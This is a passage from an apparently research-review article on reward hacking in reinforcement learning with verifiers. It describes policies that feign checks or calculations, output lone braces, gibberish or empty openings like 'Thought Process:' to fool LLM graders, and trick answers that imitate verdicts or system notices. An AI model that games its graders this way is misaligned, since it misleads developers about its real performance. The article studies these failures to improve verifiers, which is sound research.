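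When the rewarded word was "python", the policies learned to feign calculation. One response included a stated plan to use Python, some code and an arbitrary "output" of −33.054, although the correct sum is 79.637. The verifier had rewarded only the word, but the policy also learned the behaviour that usually goes with it, and this displaced the arithmetic needed for a correct answer.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between the two words with a quantity they call the conditional advantage. For a trigger phrase w, it is

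$$C(w) = \frac{1}{|S_w|}\sum_{i \in S_w} A_i^{*}$$

where S_w is the set of responses that contain the phrase and A*ᵢ is the advantage that an exact verifier would give response i. A positive value means that responses with the phrase tend to be better than average. The researchers trained a separate OLMo policy for each of about 60 three-word phrases:

- "To the result" appeared in 12.1 per cent of responses before training and had a conditional advantage of 0.27. The policy used it while adding correctly, and accuracy levelled off at 68 per cent.
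- "Reason step by" appeared about as often, in 12.8 per cent, but had a conditional advantage of −0.13. The policy ended up repeating its instructions without answering, and accuracy fell to 2 per cent.
- "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9 per cent and had a conditional advantage of −0.14. The policy stopped using it and reached 89 per cent, close to training with an exact verifier.

The last case is the most relevant to feigned checks, and it goes against the simple argument. The verifier accepted every response that contained "let me verify", but the policy did not adopt the phrase. Rad and colleagues also found that, among kinds of response that earn the same reward, GRPO tends to favour the kind that was most common at the start. This may explain the result, since correct answers made up about 16 per cent of OLMo's initial responses and could have crowded out the rarer phrase. However, this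 was a single run on arithmetic, where the policy could soon earn almost the full reward by answering correctly. Correct answers compete much less with the phrase on problems that remain too hard for the policy.

The false-positive rate before training did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted near misses by allowing errors on only one side of the right answer. The verifier then accepted fewer wrong answers at first but did more damage, apparently because it pushed the policy towards consistent over- or underestimates. Using the exact verifier at every tenth step mostly prevented the plateaus, and using it at every second step prevented the collapse. In most cases, though, the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

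### When accepted errors spread

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, provide a theory for errors that the policy can learn to produce. They assume that the verifier is fixed and never rejects a correct answer, and that updates follow the exact gradient of the reward. In their worked example, 7 per cent of accepted plain responses are wrong, compared with 32 per cent of accepted responses that claim to have checked the answer.

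Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which the policy's parameters would have to move to make correct, wrongly accepted and rejected responses more likely. The share q grows when

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive if the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours wrongly accepted responses over correct ones. This could happen if correct solutions often end with a sentence about checking and rejected ones rarely do. Reinforcing the correct solutions would then make that sentence more common, including after wrong answers. The second term is never negative and increases with q, so errors that are already common among accepted responses tend to spread faster.

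In a simplified simulation, the starting value of the share q determined the outcome. When q began at 10 per cent, both reward and correctness improved. At 30 per cent, correctness rose and then fell. At 50 per cent, correctness fell throughout while the reward kept rising.

Moya and colleagues found the same pattern in a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones were wrong. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of responses to test problems, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. The researchers had first trained the model on examples, 30 per cent of which copied the hint, so the experiment doesn't show how a model discovers a shortcut, only how an established one spreads.

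In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) let the policy discover the verifier's weakness during training. The task was to infer a rule from examples, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". One verifier tested only whether the response gave each train the right label, so a list of the eastbound trains could pass without any rule. A stricter verifier renamed the trains and cars before testing, which made such lists fail. The researchers trained two copies of a model, changing only the verifier. The gap between the two verifiers' scores appeared midway through training and kept widening for the copy trained with the weaker verifier, but stayed near zero for the other. The weaker verifier therefore caused the shortcut, although the model was skipping the required reasoning rather than falsely claiming to have checked it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*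 (2026) also reports losses in true reward when policies train against verifiers that err towards acceptance.

Errors that pass a check do not always become more common with training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared two sets of tests for the same 250 programming tasks. The original set had about three tests per task and always accepted certain wrong programs, while the other had about a hundred. Using the original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. But after 400 steps, policies trained with the two sets differed by only 0.2 points on new tasks, and the share of wrongly accepted programs had not grown. The untrained models already made the same mistakes, which suggests that training rewarded existing errors without teaching the policies to exploit the tests' gaps.

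These policies had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models or longer training might give a different result. The kind of error probably matters too. A wrong program that passes the tests for one task usually doesn't help with the next, but a policy can write "I checked this by substitution" after almost any answer, so what it learns on one problem carries over to the others.

### When does the argument fail?

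A policy cannot learn a phrase that it never produces. In Rad and colleagues' equations, a kind of response that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Egashira and colleagues saw this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. It never produced the word "python" during training, so the verifier's bias towards that word had no effect. This limit is unlikely to prevent feigned checks, because reasoning models use the language of checking from the start. A policy may still take a long time to exploit a weakness, or fail to do so. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, policies exploited six of eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 steps.

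The argument also fails if the grader's errors do not depend on the wording. Then f₁ equals f₀, and the claim does not increase the reward, however often the grader is wrong. Whether f₁ is higher than f₀ for real model graders must be measured, but Gupta and Joshi's survey includes graders that accepted generic opening phrases with no answer.

Even if the grader favours the claim, the advantage may be too small or too unreliable for the policy to learn to make it. When the verifier accepted "python" only half the time, Egashira and colleagues' policies did not exploit it. This may be because a response with an invented output received an average reward of about 0.5, less than a policy that solves most problems correctly would receive. When the verifier accepted "python" 80 per cent of the time, training was much slower, and the Qwen policy began to collapse before recovering after about 100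 steps. But this protection applies only when the trigger replaces the work of solving the problem. A policy can add a claim of checking to its best attempt without losing accuracy.

Finally, the penalty for drifting from the starting model can outweigh the gain. It is usually a coefficient β multiplied by the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved. If a policy could reach the best balance between reward and penalty, the share of each kind of response would be proportional to its starting share multiplied by exp(R/β), where R is its expected reward. Suppose that 5 per cent of responses feign a check at the start and 0.5 per cent make a real one and report it. With the rewards from the worked example, the final shares would be:

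| Penalty coefficient β | No check or claim (%) | Feigned check (%) | Real check, reported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.6 | 6.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 26.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 99.9 |

A strong penalty keeps both feigned and real checks rare. With a weak penalty, real checks eventually become the most common kind of response because they earn the highest reward, although training may stop long before then. With a penalty of intermediate strength, feigned checks are the most common, even though real checks earn more, because feigned checks started out ten times as common. These coefficients are illustrative and do not carry over directly to GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group.

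## What happened when rule-based and model-based verifiers were compared in training?

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one policy on mathematics, changing only the grader. Their study was first released as *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* and later revised as *From Accuracy to Robustness*. One model grader improved the policy. Another was better at grading ordinary answers but ended up rewarding nonsense during training.

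### How accurate were the graders before training?

The researchers drew 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets and gathered 8,000 responses, some from models that write short solutions and some from models that reason at length. GPT-4o labelled each response by comparing its final answer with the reference answer.

The researchers then ran three widely used rule-based verifiers on the responses of one strong reasoning model. Precision was at least 99 per cent on every dataset, so an answer that passed the rules was almost certainly correct. Recall, the share of correct answers that the rules accepted, varied more. It was between 92 and 95 per cent on MATH, but between 78 and 88 per cent on Skywork-OR1, a newer and harder dataset. The Hugging Face verifier, which the researchers later used in training, accepted 88 per cent of correct answers on Skywork-OR1 and about 94 per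 cent on DeepScaleR, the main training dataset. The rules therefore had less room for improvement in the main experiment than the 78 per cent figure suggests.

Recall also fell as the models being graded improved, because stronger models solve harder problems, and the answers to those problems are harder to match by rule.

Huang and colleagues planned to use the model graders in a hybrid verifier, so they tested them on the answers that the rules had rejected. A grader that guessed at random had a precision of 0.17, which implies that only about one in six of these answers was correct.

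Two of the graders were versions of the same small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The first had no training in grading. When it graded every answer on DeepScaleR without help from the rules, it accepted only 77 per cent of the correct ones, because it tended to overthink simple cases. To make a more concise grader, the researchers had the model grade a set of responses repeatedly, kept about 20,000 gradings that agreed with GPT-4o, and trained the model on them. Fine-tuning raised its average precision on the rejected answers from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

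But when combined with the rules, the two versions of the grader were almost equally accurate. On DeepScaleR, the hybrid with the untuned grader had a precision of 98.6 per cent and a recall of 96.8 per cent, compared with 98.3 and 97.3 per cent for the hybrid with the fine-tuned grader. These figures don't indicate that one hybrid would support training and the other would ruin it.

### What happened in training?

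The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a base model without instruction tuning. Each GRPO step used 1,024 questions, with eight responses to each. The researchers applied no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

The table gives the average score on six mathematics benchmarks, from the revised version of the study, and each grader's accuracy on the answers the rules had rejected. The general-verifier is a 1.5-billion-parameter grader that other researchers had trained on questions from many disciplines.

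| Grader added to the rules | Precision | Recall | Score after training | Did reward separate from GPT-4o's grade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.0 | No |
| Untuned 1.5B model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 | No |
| general-verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 57.0 | No |
| Fine-tuned 1.5B model | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 | Yes, after about 450 steps |

Verifiers' accuracy in the static test did not predict how the trained policies ranked. The general-verifier was far more accurate than the untuned model, yet the policies trained with them finished only 0.3 points apart. The fine-tuned grader was also more accurate than the untuned model, but it produced a worse policy.

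With the fine-tuned grader, the training reward rose sharply around step 450, but GPT-4o's grades did not. The policy's benchmark accuracy then fell and training collapsed. In the other runs, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grades.

The first version of the study reports the best result from each run, which was 58.1 for the run that collapsed and 58.3 for the untuned grader. A policy can reach its best score before it begins to rely on an exploit, so comparing best checkpoints can hide a collapse that the reference grade reveals.

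The benefit of the untuned grader is less certain than the failure of the fine-tuned one. In the first version, the untuned grader raised the average from 55.1 to 58.3, but more than a third of that gain came from solving three more problems on AMC23, a competition set of only 40. The lead was 3.2 points when rules scored the benchmarks and 2.0 when GPT-4o scored the same two policies. On one benchmark, Minerva Math, the policy trained with the untuned grader led 41.2 to 37.5 under rule-based scoring but trailed 50.0 to 53.3 under GPT-4o.

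The researchers repeated the comparison on two other training collections. WebInstruct consists of a broader range of questions extracted from web text.

| Training collection | Rules only | With general-verifier | With fine-tuned grader | Reward separated from GPT-4o's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-OR1 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 | At about step 400 |
| WebInstruct | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 | After about 200 steps |

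In both cases, the fine-tuned grader produced a worse policy than the rules alone, so its failure on DeepScaleR was not a chance result of one run. The general-verifier helped most on WebInstruct, where its training on many subjects was an advantage.

### What did the policy find?

Most of the answers that fooled the fine-tuned grader were either a single symbol, such as "{", or a long string of meaningless characters. Nobody had planted this weakness in the grader or shown the policy how to use it, so the runs are good evidence that a policy can discover an exploit during ordinary training. But the exploit was not feigned verification, because these answers contained no claim that anything had been checked.

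One reason is that the grader received no part of the policy's response except the extracted answer, so a feigned check in the reasoning could not have raised the grade.

The answer field could still have held such a claim, and Huang and colleagues included some among the thirteen kinds of trick answer they later wrote by hand. In training, the policy may have found a brace more easily. Mathematical typesetting uses many braces, so a formatting slip could leave one alone in the answer field, whereas a policy solving an equation would rarely write a sentence about verification there. Once the grader had accepted a few lone braces, GRPO would have made them more common, but this whole explanation is conjecture.

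*Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for agents that carry out tasks in a simulated environment, reports a similar exploit. The developers trained an agent with a verifier that used a language model for some of its checks. On search tasks, which required the agent to write a single result, it learned to fill that result with strings that looked like increasingly complex code. These overwhelmed the language model judge, which accepted them. Here too, the agent did not claim to have checked its work. The developers stopped the exploit by adding a general check of the output's style.

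### How did the grader come to accept an opening brace?

One printed transcript shows how the fine-tuned grader judged an answer. The problem was to compute 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30, the reference answer was 0.3, and the policy's whole answer was "{".

The grader first described this answer as "a set containing a single element, which is 0.3", although the policy had not written a number. Mathematicians write sets in braces, and the prompt placed the reference answer directly above the policy's answer, so the grader apparently completed the unfinished notation with the nearest number.

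It then compared the set {0.3}, which it had supplied itself, with 0.3. It claimed that a set with one element is equivalent to that element, giving {5} and 5 as an example. This is false in mathematics, though a lenient marker might overlook stray braces around a correct number. The more serious mistake was taking the number inside the braces from the reference answer.

Finally, the grader wrote that it should consider edge cases or definitions that might make the two answers different. It considered none, repeated that the set and the number were equivalent, said it was confident, and returned 1.

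The same trick could work on other questions because the reference answer supplies the missing content each time. The policy doesn't even have to attempt the problem. This makes the brace more damaging than a phrase the policy can add to its best attempt, and it helps explain why accuracy collapsed.

The grader failed differently on the meaningless strings. In one transcript, the reference answer was 2039191 and the policy's answer was a jumble of letters, digits and punctuation. The grader copied the jumble into its reasoning, then marked the two answers as equivalent without comparing them.

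Fine-tuning may have contributed to both mistakes. It was meant to make the grader more concise, and its examples were answers from a capable reasoning model, which would rarely give a lone brace or a page of random characters. The grader could do well on these examples without learning to reject answers with no content.

But the two versions differed in their prompts as well as in fine-tuning. In the static test, the untuned grader's prompt included an instruction to reject nonsense. The prompt in the fine-tuned grader's transcripts includes the question but not this instruction. The missing instruction cannot be the whole explanation, because the general-verifier was one of the trained graders given the question-based prompt, and its reward did not diverge from GPT-4o's grade.

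### Does a grader that writes no reasoning resist better?

In both transcripts, the mistake appears in the text the grader wrote before its verdict. A discriminative verifier writes no such text, so a policy cannot mislead it this way. Huang and colleagues also trained a policy on DeepScaleR with xVerify-3B, a 3-billion-parameter discriminative verifier, and compared the reward with GPT-4o's grade at seven checkpoints.

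| Training step | Training reward | GPT-4o's grade | Gap | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4326 | 0.4315 | 0.0011 | 6.9 |
| 250 | 0.5083 | 0.5047 | 0.0036 | 15.2 |
| 300 | 0.5233 | 0.5203 | 0.0030 | 18.6 |
| 350 | 0.5338 | 0.5303 | 0.0035 | 17.2 |
| 400 | 0.5551 | 0.5516 | 0.0035 | 16.2 |
| 450 | 0.5244 | 0.5232 | 0.0012 | 19.3 |
| 550 | 0.5555 | 0.5527 | 0.0029 | 21.7 |

The gap never exceeded 0.004 and did not grow. Meanwhile, the policy's score on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, roughly tripled. These figures show no sign of reward hacking.

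The run does not show that xVerify-3B avoided exploitation because it writes no reasoning. xVerify-3B has twice as many parameters as the fine-tuned grader, and its developers trained it on about 190,000 examples. The general-verifier does write reasoning, and the policy did not exploit it on DeepScaleR either. The last checkpoint came only about 100 steps after the point where the fine-tuned grader had failed, so a slower exploit might not have appeared yet.

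### What if rules cannot compare the answers?

The collections in that study mostly contain short answers, and their compilers had often selected problems that rules could check. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) examined answers that are much harder to compare. They generated about 249,000 graduate-level problems, called the Principia Collection, whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. The rules failed to match −4ni with −4in when the i was typeset differently, or to match two infinite products that differed mainly in the name of the counting variable.

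To test how reliable the rules were, the researchers compared math-verify, the Hugging Face verifier that Huang and colleagues had also used, with OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They sampled 200 answers on which the two disagreed and asked two people to judge each one. In the 168 cases where the two people agreed, o3 was right 94 per cent of the time and math-verify 6 per cent.

Half of the original sample consisted of answers that the rules had accepted and o3 had rejected, and nearly all of these answers were wrong. Rules can therefore wrongly accept complicated answers as well as wrongly reject them, but the sample contained only disagreements, so it is not evidence of how often this happens.

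Aggarwal and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three graders on each of two collections. One grader was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, which they did not train further for grading. The scores are averages over benchmarks whose answers are mathematical objects, multiple-choice options or numbers. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 13.3 before this training.

| Grader | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Principia |
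|---|---|---|
| Rules (math-verify) | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| general-verifier, 1.5B | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5 | 31.8 |

On DeepScaleR, where most answers are numbers or simple expressions, the choice of grader changed the result by less than two points. The difference was larger on Principia, where rule-based grading produced only a small improvement, the large model grader more than doubled the score, and the general-verifier left the policy worse than at the start. With the general-verifier, the score on AIME 2024 fell from 12.5 to 0.4.

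GPT-OSS-120B not only graded the policy but also wrote the training problems and produced the reference answers, by a majority vote over eight attempts. The grader and the references could therefore share mistakes, which might cast doubt on the grader's success. But the benchmark problems came from other sources, and o3 judged the answers that were mathematical objects. The policy also improved on AIME 2024, from 12.5 to 22.7, and on AIME 2025, from 10.2 to 24.0. The answers to those problems are plain numbers, so a policy that had only learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B would not have improved on them.

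The general-verifier's failure is harder to interpret. In the sample of disagreements, about one in six answers it accepted were wrong, compared with about one in 35 for GPT-OSS-120B. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can seriously damage training. However, if its mistakes had been random, Rad and colleagues' theory would predict slow learning, not a fall below the starting score. The fall suggests that the policy learned to produce wrong answers that the grader accepted, as in the run that ended in lone braces. Benchmark scores alone cannot confirm this. Confirming it would require reference grades on the training problems or an examination of the accepted answers.

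A second experiment used a smaller policy, Qwen3-1.7B, and 3,000 problems whose answers rules cannot reliably check. All the graders received reference answers. The policy's average on five sets of competition problems started at 35.2 and reached the following scores:

| Grader | Average score |
|---|---|
| Rules (math-verify) | 35.7 |
| general-verifier, 1.5B | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untuned | 40.7 |
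| Qwen3-32B, untuned | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a grader | 43.2 |

On another 3,000 problems with answers that rules can check, math-verify reached 39.6 and the trained grader 40.9. The trained grader led math-verify by 7.6 points on the hard-to-compare answers and by 1.2 points on the easy ones.

Here the larger graders could assess the whole response, which the researchers made short enough to fit by turning off the policy's long thinking mode. They point out that such a grader can find errors in the working that comparing final answers would miss. A feigned check in the response could also influence the grade. The higher scores show that the policy did not abandon the mathematics for empty claims. But the benchmarks measure whether final answers are correct, so they would not reveal a false claim of checking in a sound solution.

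### Why did some model graders help and others fail?

The type of answer clearly matters, because the general-verifier had different effects on the two collections. In both studies, policies trained with it on DeepScaleR did better than policies trained with rules alone. On Principia, training with the same grader made the policy worse. Huang and colleagues had applied rules before the general-verifier, but this would not have prevented the failure on Principia if false acceptances caused it.

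Grader size matters less consistently, and skill at the task seems to count for more than size alone. The graders in Huang and colleagues' main training runs had between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, because larger ones would have made training too slow. The most successful graders in the later study were far larger, but an untuned Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters still added 5.5 points in that study's second experiment. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the reference answers, the same small model raised the policy's average to 38.8, while Llama-3.1-8B, several times as large, reached only 35.7. Qwen3-32B reached 41.9 and GPT-OSS-120B 41.3.

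For open-ended answers, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares a weak training grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. On a sample of medical and science responses, the weak grader agreed with a panel of models on 76 to 82 per cent of judgements and the strong one on 92 per cent. With the strong grader, the training reward stayed close to the panel's grade. The panel still rejected between 15 and 28 per cent of the rubric criteria that the strong grader newly credited during training, but this share did not rise, and the policy did not increasingly exploit the grader's mistakes.

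GRPO compares the responses in a group, so some of a verifier's mistakes matter less than others. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* reports that a language-model judge's errors did no harm when they left the ranking of the responses unchanged.

Fine-tuning harmed the grader in one study and helped in the other. One possible reason is the source of the training examples. Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to grade without reference answers, using responses from three different models, and then used each version to train the same 1.7B policy:

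| Responses used to train the grader | Policy's average score |
|---|---|
| None (untuned grader) | 41.9 |
| From Llama-3.1-8B | 41.1 |
| From Qwen3-8B | 40.4 |
| From the policy itself | 43.4 |

All three trained graders became more accurate on new examples of the kind they were trained on, but only the one trained on the policy's own responses produced a better policy. Huang and colleagues trained their grader on answers from a 32B reasoning model but used it to grade Qwen2.5-7B, and this mismatch may have made it less reliable. Training the grader on examples from the policy at the start of training might not have been enough either, because a lone brace became common only after the grader began to reward it.

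Differences in training length also limit the comparison. The policy in Huang and colleagues' main experiment had produced about 3.7 million graded responses when it began to exploit the fine-tuned grader. The 1.7B policy in the later study produced at most 256,000, so an exploit that takes as long to develop would not have had time to appear. The runs on Principia produced up to 8.2 million responses, and the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B still improved greatly. But the researchers saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and reported the one that did best on validation problems, so the score would not show whether the policy got worse later.

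## Do graders accept a claim of checking on its own?

In the training runs by Huang and colleagues, the policy fooled the fine-tuned grader with lone braces and meaningless strings, not with claims of checking. To find out what else graders would accept, the researchers wrote thirteen kinds of trick answer by hand. They paired each of 471 DeepScaleR problems with one answer of every kind and tested sixteen graders on them.

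One kind, called "answer explanation", consists of three unfinished statements. The first begins "The answer is correct. I verified this by checking step by step". The second appeals to mathematical principles, and the third introduces a proof. None of them gives an answer, so a grader that compares them with the reference answer should reject them all.

Two other kinds only assert correctness. One is a single word, such as "Correct" or "Exactly", and the other is a sentence that claims some authority, such as "Based on my training data, this is definitely correct". One of these sentences also mentions having analysed the problem, which comes close to a claim of having done work. The table shows the percentage of each kind that some of the graders accepted, with single punctuation marks for comparison.

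| Grader | Claims a check, reason or proof | Assertion in a sentence | Assertion in a word | Single symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 77.9 | 20.8 | 12.7 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 61.6 | 30.2 | 5.9 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 37.8 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.5 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.6 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
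| Fine-tuned 1.5B model | 27.6 | 35.0 | 11.5 | 29.5 |
| general-verifier | 28.5 | 22.1 | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| xVerify-3B | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Thirteen of the sixteen graders accepted claims of a check, a reason or a proof more often than a single word. The mathematics models accepted these claims much more often than general models of the same size from the same family. xVerify-3B, a discriminative grader, accepted almost nothing.

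Several of the remaining kinds of answer give the grader instructions or imitate the format of its verdict. They test whether a grader follows text in the answer field, which is a different weakness from accepting a claim. Qwen2.5-72B rejected every claim of a check, reason or proof but accepted 10 per cent of the answers that imitated a system notice.

### How much is due to the verification sentence?

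The rates in the first column combine results for three statements. Huang and colleagues chose one of the three at random for each problem and did not report them separately, so the rate for "I verified this" alone is unknown. If each statement appeared in about a third of the cases, the other two could account for at most 66.7 of the 77.9 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so that grader must have accepted "I verified this" at least a third of the time. For every other grader, the rate for "I verified this" could be zero.

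Some of the acceptance is also unrelated to the claim of checking, since Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted 44.4 per cent of single symbols, which claim nothing. The trick answers contain no mathematical answer, so the probe doesn't measure how much more often a grader accepts a wrong answer when it comes with a claim of checking.

Graders with this problem can still score well on ordinary accuracy tests. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested several of the same graders on 1,000 responses from a policy, half right and half wrong. Balanced accuracy, the average of a grader's accuracy on right and wrong answers, was 96.7 per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 98.8 per cent for general-verifier.

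The probe also poorly predicts whether a policy will exploit a grader during training. The untuned 1.5B grader accepted 23.6 per cent of single symbols and 20.8 per cent of random strings, yet the policy trained with it did not exploit it. Fine-tuning lowered the rate for random strings to 10.6 per cent, but the policy trained with that version did use meaningless strings. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to find the untuned grader's flaws. Chance may also have contributed.

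### A policy that wrote only the opening

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the True-Thinking Score, found a related weakness when a training run failed, as reported in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions drawn from web text, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct grading its responses. They used REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO, with four responses to each question. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the policy moved far from its starting model despite a small penalty for doing so.

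The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94.26 per cent of them with "Thought Process:" and nothing more. Another 3 per cent of its responses were "Let's solve this problem step by step." The grader marked about 90 per cent of these responses as correct.

Nobody had shown the policy these phrases, so the run is evidence of an exploit that emerged in training. The phrases resemble a feigned check because they announce work that never follows, but they don't claim that anything has been verified. The acceptance rate explains why the policy stopped attempting the questions. Giving up increases the reward only if the grader accepts the empty opening more often than the policy's real attempts, and at 90 per cent it probably did.

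### Which graders accept an empty opening?

To find out how common the weakness was, Zhao and colleagues submitted ten short strings as complete responses. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark. The other six were openings such as "Thought process:" and "Solution", including translations of "Solution" into Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The questions came from two general collections and three mathematical ones (GSM8K, MATH, and past AIME competition problems). General-purpose graders had to reply with only "yes" or "no" and were prompted to reject any unclear or incomplete solution.

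Every acceptance is a false positive. The table gives the average acceptance rate across the ten strings and the highest rate for any one string on any collection.

| Grader | All five collections | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 95.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9 | 79.1 | 85.6 | 82.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 90.9 |
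| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 57.7 |
| general-verifier | 9.7 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 87.0 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 37.3 |

OpenAI's o1 had the lowest average acceptance rate of these graders, but it accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." on 37.3 per cent of GSM8K questions. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet accepted these strings less than 3 per cent of the time on each general collection, but more than a quarter of the time on MATH and AIME. Under either grader, a policy that replaced its answers with these strings would lose reward, except on problems it almost never solves. It would avoid that loss if it could add a phrase to a real attempt instead.

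Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o as their reference grader, but here it accepted one opening on more than half of the GSM8K questions. A reference grader can therefore have the same weakness as the training grader, although GPT-4o did expose the exploits in Huang and colleagues' runs, where the prompt asked it to compare the answers step by step.

A list of forbidden phrases would not be enough. Zhao and colleagues searched a large body of text for sentences similar in meaning to their openings. GPT-4o accepted one of the sentences they found, "Let's do this step by step.", on 50 per cent of GSM8K questions.

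The two studies report very different results for Qwen2.5-72B. It accepted 0.4 per cent of Huang and colleagues' single symbols, but Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted a lone full stop on 78.6 per cent of MATH questions. The strings are too alike to explain the gap. The prompts are a more likely cause, so a false-positive rate describes a model together with its prompt. Zhao and colleagues included the question, labelled the response a "solution process" and required an immediate verdict. Huang and colleagues' standard prompt for untrained graders left out the question and told them to reject nonsense.

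### Do larger graders, written reasoning or voting help?

Larger graders did not consistently accept fewer of the strings. Across seven Qwen2.5 models, the false-positive rate was lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion, fell at 7 to 14 billion and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. But the 0.5B model's agreement with human judgements was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.10, compared with 0.88 for the 14B and 72B models. The two Llama models accepted the strings about equally often, although one is almost nine times the size of the other.

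The results of Huang and colleagues' probe are more favourable to larger models. Averaged over all thirteen kinds of trick answer, acceptance fell from 6.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 1.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B. But the 32B model accepted more claims of a check, reason or proof than either the 7B or the 14B model.

Zhao and colleagues also had four graders reason in writing before giving a verdict, and took the majority of five sampled verdicts for each response. They made both changes at once, so the results don't show the effect of either alone. The table gives the average acceptance rates before and after the changes, in per cent.

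| Grader | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | All five collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8 → 87.6 | 22.1 → 51.6 | 3.9 → 4.2 | 12.6 → 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6 → 95.5 | 78.7 → 81.0 | 54.0 → 38.1 | 66.8 → 50.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.1 → 77.9 | 85.6 → 42.5 | 82.0 → 7.9 | 76.9 → 41.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 83.4 → 96.7 | 87.7 → 82.8 | 89.1 → 57.4 | 80.6 → 69.4 |

Three of the four graders improved on average, but Qwen2.5-7B, previously one of the more reliable, began accepting most empty responses on GSM8K.

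Voting is unlikely to fix an error that a grader makes consistently. If a grader accepts a response 30 per cent of the time, a majority of five independent verdicts accepts it about 16 per cent of the time, but if the grader accepts it 90 per cent of the time, the majority does so 99 per cent of the time. A panel of different models would help only if they made different mistakes, and Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

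### Does the grader solve the problem itself?

Zhao and colleagues noticed that Claude 4 sometimes ignored its instructions, solved the question itself and compared the reference answer with its own solution. They suggest that large graders tend to do this. Such a grader would accept any response from the policy as long as the grader's own solution matched the reference, so a claim of checking would earn no more reward than a response containing only a colon.

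Zhao and colleagues' main evidence comes from removing the question from the grader's prompt, which leaves the grader with nothing to solve. For Qwen2.5-72B, the average false-positive rate fell from 87.6 per cent to zero on GSM8K, from 78.7 to 2.8 on MATH, and from 54.0 to zero on AIME. On NaturalReasoning, a general collection, it fell only from 62.3 to 50.1. Qwen2.5-7B also improved on every collection. They recommend leaving out the question when grading mathematics, but warn that on general questions a grader often needs it to tell whether two answers agree.

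This result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. When the question is included, "Solution" can look like the start of a response. When the question is removed, the grader has only a word and a number that plainly don't match, so it might reject the word even if it had never tried to solve anything.

The results with written reasoning are better evidence. A grader that reasons in writing can try to solve the problem, and if it relies on its own solution, it should accept fewer empty responses as problems get harder. All four graders in the table show this pattern. Llama-3-8B, for example, accepted 77.9 per cent on GSM8K, 42.5 on MATH and 7.9 on AIME. When it had to answer at once, it accepted about 80 per cent on all three. A model is unlikely to solve most AIME problems without writing anything down, so those immediate acceptances must have another cause.

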